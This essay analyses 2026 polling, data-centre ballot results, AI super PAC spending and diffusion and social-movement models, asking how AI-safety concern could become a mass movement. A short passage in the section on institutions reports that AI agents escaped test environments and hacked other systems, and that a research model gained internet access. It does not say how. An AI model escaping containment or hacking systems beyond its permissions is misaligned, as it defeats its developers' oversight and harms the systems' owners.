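In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI-caused extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. Over nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction therefore ranked at least two other issues above AI. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as their jobs.

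Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans politically. Opinion on AI could harden just as quickly after a disaster. Another explanation is that some respondents tell pollsters extinction is likely without believing it the way they believe everyday facts. Each explanation is probably true of some people.

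The elections of November 2026 tested whether worry about AI affected how people voted. The results seemed to strongly favour AI's opponents. In local votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, voters sided with the opponents of development in 40 of 41 contests. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that they approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other large projects.

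Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 ballot measures related to data centres. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Its margins were biggest when measures asked about data centres directly. Advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres averaged 81% against, while procedural rules that never mentioned them averaged only 51% in favour.

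These were towns where someone had cared enough to get a question onto the ballot, so the margins are weak evidence of national opinion. But exit polls by NBC and CBS each found that 76% of voters nationwide opposed a data centre in their own community. In CBS's poll, 62% of Republicans were opposed.

### A major factor for 56%, the main one for 1%

Pollsters then gave seemingly incompatible accounts of why people voted as they did. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a Newsweek webinar a week later that AI came last, at 1%, when the firm asked what drove people's votes.

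The two figures can both be right because NBC let voters call as many issues important as they liked. Government corruption was rated crucial or major by 90% of voters, the cost of living by 89%, the war in Iran by 74%, immigration enforcement by 73%, and AI and data centres by 56%. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues. A voter who cared most about prices but also disliked a nearby data centre would count towards the 56%, but would name prices if asked for the one issue that drove their vote.

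Buchanan gave the 1% figure in conversation, without the wording of the question, but other polls that made people choose one issue got similar results. In October, 3% of voters told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. TrueDot also got 3% when it asked 1,952 registered voters which issue was most important to their vote, in a survey that OpenAI paid for.

TrueDot also ran an experiment on question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, the total was 33%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since people find it awkward to answer "not at all" when asked "how much". So perhaps a third of voters gave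 the issue some weight, and a few per cent put it first. That is still a lot for a subject that, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out, nobody would have named as their top issue in 2024.

Politicians treated data centres as an election issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes tough positions on data centres in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, and those who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with less to attack. That would explain why the adverts didn't help, but not why the candidates who ran them did worse.

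### Is a vote against a data centre a vote for AI safety?

Voters' worries about data centres are mostly not about AI risk. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Even the 15% who chose harms from AI may include people thinking of lost jobs or fake videos rather than a loss of human control. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, and the leading reasons, according to Texas Scorecard (2026), were electricity costs at 72% and water use at 64%.

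Annenberg's two surveys provide better evidence because they tracked changes in opinion. Between early spring and summer, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who wanted more regulation rose by less than the margin of error. If fear of AI had been driving the opposition, both should have risen.

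People's use of AI also makes little difference to whether they oppose a local data centre. Heavy users were much less likely than people who never used AI to expect it to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a data centre in their area (60% against 64%). Similarly, in a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of Donald Trump's strongest supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but more opposed a data centre within ten miles of home (40%) than supported one (29%).

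The best evidence on the other side comes from the AI Policy Institute, which found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them with no rules on AI. When the alternative came with AI guardrails, including protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers, 38% still wanted the ban. The guardrails therefore made the difference for about a fifth of voters. However, the question left out electricity bills, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* notes that in an earlier Politico poll, an extra $5 a month cut support for a local data centre from 37% to 23%.

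Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke alongside Buchanan, thought broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. That fits what Buchanan heard in focus groups, where people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. The backlash may therefore give AI safety campaigners allies, though many of these allies would be satisfied if electricity became cheaper.

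### What did the AI super PACs buy?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation more directly. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

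Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also wanted to halt the building of data centres, so voters in the district couldn't have chosen between the two on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that Bores had been polling in single figures before the attacks made him nationally known.

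In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, as one would expect in a bad year for the party. The results are reasonable evidence that spending couldn't make voters like the AI industry, but poor evidence that voters wanted AI safety, because Public First's spending also failed in New York and the insult that caught on in South Carolina was about data centres.

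### An audience of millions, a small membership

If 27% of registered voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, that is more than 40 million people, but hardly any of them have joined a group working on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known campaign groups, claimed more than 65,000 newsletter subscribers worldwide in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), and subscribing takes little effort.

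PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, comes closer to active membership. It calls for an international halt to training the most powerful systems and holds protests outside AI companies. Up to 2025, the protests usually drew dozens of people. There seems to be no independent count of its active members.

The campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book invites people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. This condition removes the fear of marching alone, but people may still be tempted to leave the marching to others, as Olson described. Even if all 100,000 came, they would be about one in 2,700 American adults.

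ControlAI, a British non-profit, has reached a large audience by paying for videos on other creators' YouTube channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator had 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. So far the viewers are mostly people who like science videos. This spending is a change of strategy, because wealthy donors had previously put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions.

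Local opponents of data centres are much better at getting people to act than AI safety groups, none of which has shown that it can mobilise voters as residents of Wilmington, Ohio, did. The residents collected enough signatures to put four rezoning decisions on the ballot. In November, about 80% of voters rejected the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

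### Institutions have moved further than members

AI safety has had the most success with institutions, and the European Union has gone furthest in adopting it. The EU's AI Act covers many ordinary uses of AI, but also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

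The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Even so, unlike a voluntary policy, the Act binds companies whose managers have no sympathy with AI safety.

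Companies have also begun to pause AI development, which few of them would have considered a few years ago. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These decisions show that the companies are now willing to pause, but not that they will remain willing, since their chief executives can also end a pause.

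Outside evaluators are harder to get rid of quietly. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. METR has already used its position to criticise Anthropic. In its October review, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's current models was probably low, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. But no American law requires Anthropic to give METR access.

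In Washington, events have drawn more attention than marches. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that raised fears about cyberattacks, made the subject far more visible there in the spring. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes how members of both parties were floating proposals by September, after developers lost control of models in several high-profile incidents.

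Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Anthropic has circulated a much milder draft, under which the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither proposal is law. Most voters tell pollsters they want legislation of this kind, but only a few per cent consider AI important enough to vote against a member of Congress who lets both proposals fail.

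## How do ideas pass from a few people to many?

Someone can come to favour AI regulation while answering a poll, but it takes more to persuade them to give away a tenth of their income or travel to a protest. Much of that persuasion comes from other people. Social scientists have built several models of how this happens, but they built them to explain things like why people adopt new seed corn, buy television sets or join riots, so it matters what each model assumes.

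### What makes a practice spread

Blue jeans and pocket calculators took only five or six years to become widespread in the United States, while seat belts took decades. The American communication scholar Everett Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, explained such differences by five properties of the new practice. He expected a practice to spread faster if people think it is better than what it replaces (*relative advantage*), if it fits their values, past experience and needs (*compatibility*), if it is simple to understand, if people can try it on a small scale (*trialability*), and if others can see the results (*observability*).

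The model assumes that most people judge a new practice by the experience of others like themselves and pay little attention to scientific studies, and that perceptions matter more than facts. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, a health worker's campaign to persuade people to boil their drinking water failed, even though boiling would have protected them from disease. The villagers didn't understand the germ theory behind the advice, and boiling conflicted with their traditional division of things into hot and cold. Iowa farmers, by contrast, could plant a little hybrid seed corn and see how it grew. In one well-known study, every farmer who adopted it had first tried it on part of his land.

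In the studies Rogers reviewed, the five properties together accounted for 49 to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But most of the people in those studies were American commercial farmers, judging products that would make them money. Rogers thought the evidence on simplicity was inconclusive and the evidence on trialability weak.

The table applies his definitions to Giving What We Can's 10% pledge and to support for AI regulation. The scores are rough judgements.

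| Property | 10% pledge | Support for AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Low for most people: the giver becomes poorer and strangers benefit | Medium: protection from serious harm, but uncertain and perhaps years away |
| Compatibility | Medium: religious tithing is familiar, but most donors prefer causes closer to home | High: governments already regulate medicines and aircraft |
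| Simplicity | High: one number to remember | High as a principle, low once a bill has to say which models it covers |
| Trialability | Medium: the full pledge is for life, but people can take a smaller, temporary one first | High for an opinion, low for a national law |
| Observability | Low: donations are private and their effects far away | Low: success means that a disaster doesn't happen |

The pledge to give away 10% of one's income does worst on relative advantage, which is how much better a practice seems than the one it replaces. Rogers considered this one of the best predictors of how fast a practice spreads. A trial period lets people find out whether they can live on the other 90%, but they still have to want to give.

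AI regulation, like insurance, vaccination and seat belts, is what Rogers called a preventive innovation, something people adopt now to avoid a harm that may come later. According to Rogers's *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), these spread slowly, in part because the reward is delayed. A driver who wears a seat belt for forty years without crashing never sees a benefit, and a successful AI law could look just as unnecessary. The high support for regulation in polls is consistent with this, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The delay becomes a problem when a legislature has to impose costs on companies today.

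A law has an advantage over the pledge because its supporters don't have to win people over one at a time. American cities started adding fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager made the decision than when voters made it in a referendum. Rogers thought that decisions generally take longer when more people take part in them. That helps explain how AI safety could get into company policies and European law with so few members.

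Rogers also noticed that people change ideas as they adopt them. In 1954 he asked an Iowa farmer whether he used a new weed spray. The farmer described his own peculiar ways of using it, but Rogers just recorded him as an adopter. He later came to think that researchers had been missing something important by ignoring such changes. A pollster who counts supporters of "AI safety" has much the same problem, because those supporters may mean different things by the term.

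### How fast adoption grows

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the process into an equation. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he tested it on past sales of eleven kinds of long-lasting household goods, and it gave good estimates of when sales peaked and how high. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, write it as

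dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − *F* is the share still to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence others to adopt. The number of adopters so far is *F* multiplied by the ceiling, *m*, the number of people who will ever adopt. The basic model assumes that the ceiling is fixed, that nobody drops out, and that earlier adopters influence everyone else equally.

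Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 people, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.4, with time in years. At the start *F* is 0, so people adopt at a rate of 1% of the ceiling, or 100 people, a year. When half have adopted, the rate is 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.105, or 1,050 people a year. At 90%, existing adopters have a stronger influence on each person who hasn't adopted, but so few of those people remain that the rate drops to 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.037, or 370 people a year. Because adoption is slow, then fast, then slow again, the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption is fastest after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, which is nine years here.

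The table's middle column shows the total number of adopters over time. The right-hand column is for an idea with a ceiling ten times as high, a lower *p* (0.001) and a slightly lower *q* (0.38).

| Years since the start | Adopters, ceiling of 10,000 | Adopters, ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | 301 | 299 |
| 3 | 558 | 558 |
| 4 | 920 | 934 |
| 6 | 2,070 | 2,266 |
| 9 | 4,878 | 7,264 |
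| 12 | 7,684 | 20,082 |
| 18 | 9,751 | 71,385 |

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

At the end of each of the first three years, the two ideas differ by no more than two adopters. Real counts are much noisier than that, so nobody could tell from the early figures which idea would stall at 10,000 and which would reach 100,000.

A simpler model, with imitation only, shows where the difficulty comes from. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) gives the ceiling in that model as

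m = qY / (q − r),

where *Y* is the current number of adopters and *r* is their current growth rate. Early on, hardly anyone has adopted and *r* is almost equal to *q*. The bottom of the fraction is then close to zero, and tiny errors have huge effects. If *q* is 0.40 and measured growth is 39%, the ceiling is 40 times the current number. If measured growth is 38%, it is only 20 times the current number.

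Forecasters who fit these curves tend to guess too low. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that the estimated ceiling often sits close to the latest count and rises as new data come in. In simulations resembling real marketing problems, the estimate could be 20% too low even when the Bass model was exactly right. In *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021), a Bass curve fitted to global smartphone sales levelled off immediately after the last data point, though nothing else suggested that the market was full. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) reports that a Bass forecast of solar adoption was off by 47% on average because adoption was still at an early stage, while a model of individual households' choices was off by 16%.

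Forecasters could misread the number of 10% pledgers in the same way. It has grown by an average of 40% a year, but grew by only about 12% in 2025. Putting those two rates into the formula gives a ceiling of about 14,300, which would mean the number of pledgers is already at 70% of its limit. But on this kind of curve, the number of new pledges each year peaks at the halfway point, so it should now be falling, and in 2025 it rose by 24%. The slower growth of recent years therefore needs another explanation, perhaps the damage from FTX.

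The ceiling can also change over time. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a version of the model in which the ceiling depends on how far knowledge of the innovation has spread. That version seems to fit effective altruism better, since people can't join a movement they have never heard of. But a more flexible model has more unknowns to estimate from the same few data points. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added such flexibility to models of six innovations, their estimates shifted even more as new data arrived.

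### How one person can stop a cascade

The basic Bass model treats people as alike. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled what happens when they differ. Everyone chooses between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and can see how many others have joined. Each person has a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

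Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The other 99 people are the same. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

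A perfect chain of thresholds from 0 to 99 is unusually fragile, but more natural crowds can be almost as unpredictable. Granovetter also modeled crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was just under 12.2, about six people rioted. When it was slightly higher, nearly everyone did, even though the average threshold was still 25.

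Widespread sympathy for a cause is a poor guide to whether people will act. A hundred people who would each happily join a single protester will all stay at home if nobody goes first. The pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others promise to do the same avoids this problem by setting the same high threshold for everyone, so nobody has to go first. But it can't start small and grow as an ordinary protest can, so the march won't happen if only 90,000 people sign.

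Granovetter's model is better at explaining surprises than at predicting them, because people often don't know their own thresholds and observers can usually infer them only after people have acted. The model also takes people's preferences as given, so it does little to explain how someone comes to care about AI risk.

### Behaviour that takes more than one contact

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see the whole crowd, but in ordinary life people mostly see their friends, who influence them more than strangers do. Granovetter gave the example of someone who will riot once half the crowd does. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, this person stays out. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice, the riot seems to include 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

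Sociologists call a behaviour a *complex contagion* if people need reinforcement from several contacts before they take it up. A cold or news of a job opening is usually a simple contagion, because one contact can be enough to pass it on. Giving up meat or joining a risky protest is more likely to be complex, because people want reassurance that it is sensible and that they won't be alone.

This changes which friendships matter. Suppose 40 people sit around a large table and each knows the two people on each side. Each will adopt a new habit once two people they know have it. If two neighbours start, the next person along knows both of them and adopts it. The person after that then knows two adopters, and the habit spreads all the way round. If one of the original pair also has a friend on the far side of the table, a rumour would jump across at once, but the habit wouldn't, because the distant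 friend knows only one adopter. Friendships that link separate groups therefore spread news well but are much less useful for spreading commitments.

Rogers also described a study of how 1,028 housewives in five Guatemalan villages adopted five new foods. The foods spread faster in villages where people were more closely connected. Rogers stressed, too, that ideas pass most easily between people who are alike. Both observations fit effective altruism's growth through university groups and conferences, and its difficulty spreading much beyond them. That growth is only weak evidence of complex contagion, though, because people who go to an effective altruism conference were already more likely than most to pledge.

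### Can a committed quarter change everyone's mind?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority has to be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random within their group and showed them a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, winning 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw their partner's answer, but they didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

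The researchers then had secretly recruited confederates push a different name and never give in. They ran five pairs of groups, with confederates making up less than 25% of one group in each pair and between 25 and 31% of the other. All five smaller minorities failed. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over most of the other players, and in the groups with 25 to 27% confederates, the new name reached between 72 and 100% of them. The largest minority to fail made up 21% of its group. In one pair, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

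These results matched a computer model in which people choose whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 or so interactions. In large simulated populations, the tipping point came at about 24%.

The Annenberg School for Communication, where Centola works, announced the findings under the title *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. But Centola and his colleagues wrote that they didn't expect 25% to be a universal value. In their model, the tipping point rises to about 40% if people remember their last 100 interactions, and falls below 10% if they like the new option twice as much as the old one.

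Politics also differs from the game in ways this model leaves out. The players had no reason to care whether the face was called Mary or something else, and they earned money only by agreeing. Voters care about the outcome and don't lose money when a neighbour disagrees. In a version of the model where people preferred the old convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger. But that version is still about matching, and it doesn't include people who think the new convention is wrong or who would lose money because of it.

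Another difference is that nobody organised to defend the old name, whereas AI safety campaigners face opponents with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Each player could also meet anyone in the group, while a quarter of a country's population might be a majority in a few cities and almost absent elsewhere.

Comparing the 25% with the 27% of voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction would be especially misleading, because the confederates pushed their name in every round, while very few of those voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of American adults with comparable commitment would be more than 65 million people, far more than the 3.5% of a population that some campaigners treat as enough for a protest movement to succeed.

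The experiment is more useful for understanding conventions inside an organisation, where people work together and gain from doing things the same way. If a quarter of the engineers at a company always asked for a written safety review before starting a large training run, their colleagues might begin to do the same. But a chief executive who disliked the delay could forbid the reviews.

### Cheap opinions and costly commitments

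In Granovetter's model, people have higher thresholds when they have more to lose by acting. He expected teachers without tenure, who could more easily lose their jobs, to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining. By the same reasoning, people should need little encouragement to adopt an opinion about AI rules, perhaps just one news report or a remark from a friend. For someone earning $60,000, a 10% pledge costs $6,000 a year, and most people would want to know others who had made the pledge and didn't regret it.

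Suppose 1% of the population has adopted an opinion or commitment, these adopters are spread evenly across the country, and everyone has 50 acquaintances whose example could influence them. About 40% of people then know at least one adopter, but only 1.4% know three or more. An opinion that people adopt after one contact can therefore spread quickly, while a commitment that takes three can barely get started. If the adopters are instead concentrated, so that they make up 10% of the people on some campuses, about 89% of the people there know at least three.

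Opinions can spread across a whole country at once, while demanding commitments are likely to grow mainly where members already know one another. Rogers found that mass media are good at making people aware of something new, and that personal contact is better at persuading them to adopt it. If that holds for AI safety, sponsored videos with millions of views will raise awareness more than membership, unless viewers also meet people who have joined.

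Making a commitment easier or more rewarding should help it spread, but may attract people who care less about it. Rogers drew this lesson from family-planning programmes that paid people to take part. The payments brought in more people, but those who joined partly for the money had less reason to continue. An easier pledge to donate would probably recruit more donors, but a larger share of them might stop giving.

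## How often do movements get what they want?

Diffusion models help explain how a movement grows, but not how often movements win. Counting the successes among past movements gives an estimate, but it depends heavily on who chose which movements to count.

### The trouble with famous examples

Lists of well-known movements contain mostly successes, because success makes a movement well known. Kolb's list in *Protest and Opportunities* is more careful than most. It includes the abolition of slavery, the welfare state and votes for women, but also three failures: the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, the attempt to stop global warming, and the attempt to prevent the invasion of Iraq. But even these failures are famous, and each campaign had millions of supporters, more than most failed movements ever attract.

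People who study only successes, or only failures, can misjudge what causes success, an error known as selection on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 movements start, 100 of them succeed, and 90 of those 100 had a charismatic founder. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that a movement needs a charismatic founder. But if 810 of the 900 failures also had one, the success rate was 10% with or without a charismatic founder.

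Comparisons meant as a warning pick out failures instead, but one failed movement is no better as evidence than one successful one. In 2015 the philosopher John Gray, reviewing a book by Peter Singer, predicted that effective altruism would go the way of the now forgotten "church of positivism" founded by Auguste Comte, the French thinker who coined the word "altruism". *Reference movements for Effective Altruism*, an EA Forum discussion that quotes the review, also mentions the early Christians, the Quakers, Marxism and cryonics. The person who started the discussion pointed out that most movements as small as EA was then probably left no record, so many of the failures will never be known.

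### Fifty-three American groups

The sociologist William Gamson avoided much of this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by choosing his cases at random. His team searched histories of the United States for groups that had challenged an opponent between 1800 and 1945 by mobilising people who were not yet organised. They drew a random sample from the list and ended up with 53 groups, ranging from steelworkers who wanted a union to cyclists who wanted better roads.

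Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won *acceptance* if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it spoke for. It won *new advantages* if those people got some of what they wanted during the campaign or soon after. The two measures give four possible outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
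| Not accepted | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Of the 53 groups, 26 (49%) won new advantages. The rate for all movements is probably lower, since a group had to be noticeable enough for historians to mention it. Critics also objected that trade unions made up a large share of the sample.

Most groups either won on both measures or lost on both, but AI safety could easily get a mixed result. Gamson would call it preemption if Congress passed strict rules after a disaster but refused to deal with any AI safety organisation, and co-optation if researchers got seats on advisory boards but nothing binding changed.

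Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, reviews the traits associated with success in Gamson's data. Groups did better if they had a single issue, were centralised, had a formal organisation, avoided splits, and offered members something that non-members couldn't get. Offering such benefits is one way to address Olson's problem of sympathisers who don't take part. By these standards EA, whose causes range from malaria to factory farming, looks weaker than AI safety, though AI safety has its own split between people who want to regulate AI and people who want to halt its development.

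Gamson compared groups on one feature at a time, which can mislead if, say, centralised groups also tend to have modest aims. He published his full dataset, so other researchers could reanalyse it with methods that weigh several features together. Steedly and Foley found that the best predictor of success was whether a group tried to *displace* its opponent, meaning to remove it rather than change what it does. Groups that didn't try to do this were more likely to succeed. The next best predictors were having many allies, avoiding splits, setting specific and limited goals, and being willing to use tactics that hurt opponents. Mirowsky and Ross also concluded that factors under a group's control, above all its beliefs and goals, mattered more than outside support or circumstances.

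Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and disagreed. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that the timing of success depended on broad national crises. If he is right, the prospects of AI safety groups depend less on how well they run themselves than on whether something goes badly wrong with AI while they are active. Frey and colleagues later ran the analysis on three versions of the data, including one with Goldstone's corrections. Groups that did not try to displace their opponents, and groups that did not split, were still more likely to win new advantages. On that evidence, a campaign to make AI companies meet safety standards has better prospects than one to shut them down.

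Fifty-three cases are too few to settle much more than that, and even a clear pattern may not show what caused what. Gamson found that groups that used violence did better than average, but he suspected that they turned to violence when they were already confident of winning. Studies of strikes conflict. In Giugni's review, violence was associated with failure in Italy between 1878 and 1903 and almost always harmed American unions, but a study of French strikes found that it was associated with success.

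### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan did a larger study, covering 323 violent and peaceful campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth at first suspected that the famous peaceful victories were outliers, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

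A campaign counted as a success only if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. These figures are far more useful than a list of famous revolutions because they include failures, though critics argue that some failed peaceful uprisings are missing from the data.

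Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had won, which became known as the "3.5% rule". The figure includes only people who visibly took part in a campaign's largest event, such as a mass demonstration, not everyone who took part over the years.

The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions. Chenoweth (2024) acknowledges in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that a movement that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined at its peak. Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. Reaching 3.5% isn't necessary either, since most of the nonviolent movements that won never did. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency rather than a law, and thinks that organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as numbers.

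Success rates for these campaigns have also fallen, from a peak of 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to governments learning to keep their security forces loyal, and partly to movements relying too much on street protest now that the internet makes it easier to gather a crowd.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people, about 120 times the number that Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters hope to bring to Washington. Surveys can make this threshold look closer than it is when they count people who went to different protests on different days. *Protest in Trump's America* (Fisher, 2026), for example, reports that 16% of more than 23,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2026 said they had taken part in protest.

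### Why the rule doesn't carry over to reform

More importantly for AI safety campaigners, the data contain no campaigns like theirs. Matthews (2020), a member of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, points out in the critique *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that the data include no campaigns for environmental laws or better working conditions. They also include no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Extinction Rebellion had nevertheless told its supporters that mobilising 3.5% of the population always succeeds. In a 2016 radio interview, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet" whether similar success rates apply to campaigns for goals such as nuclear disarmament or women's rights.

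Mass protest probably has less power over an elected government than over a dictator. A dictator depends on soldiers and police who obey orders, and a huge crowd can lead them to refuse. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some said afterwards that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. An elected government facing a march about AI doesn't need to use force, because it can grant a few of the demands, give the leaders a place on a committee, or wait for the next election.

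The rule is hard to judge in a democracy, as New Zealand's experience shows. In September 2019 an estimated 170,000 New Zealanders, 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch declared that this was enough to change the world. Six weeks later parliament passed a law committing the country to cut emissions of most greenhouse gases to net zero by 2050. But the government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike can't have caused it. Earlier protests may have helped.

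The 3.5% figure may also predict success less reliably when movements aim for it. The campaigns in the data weren't trying to reach a threshold. They had usually been organising for a long time, and their large crowds reflected wider support. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, quotes Chenoweth's warning that "no one knows whether the rule will hold" once people deliberately aim for it.

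### What rain can reveal about protest

To find out whether protests change anything, researchers have to separate the effects of protests from the effects of the opinions that produced them. A town with many angry conservatives is likely to hold a big rally and then elect a conservative, even if the rally has no effect on the election.

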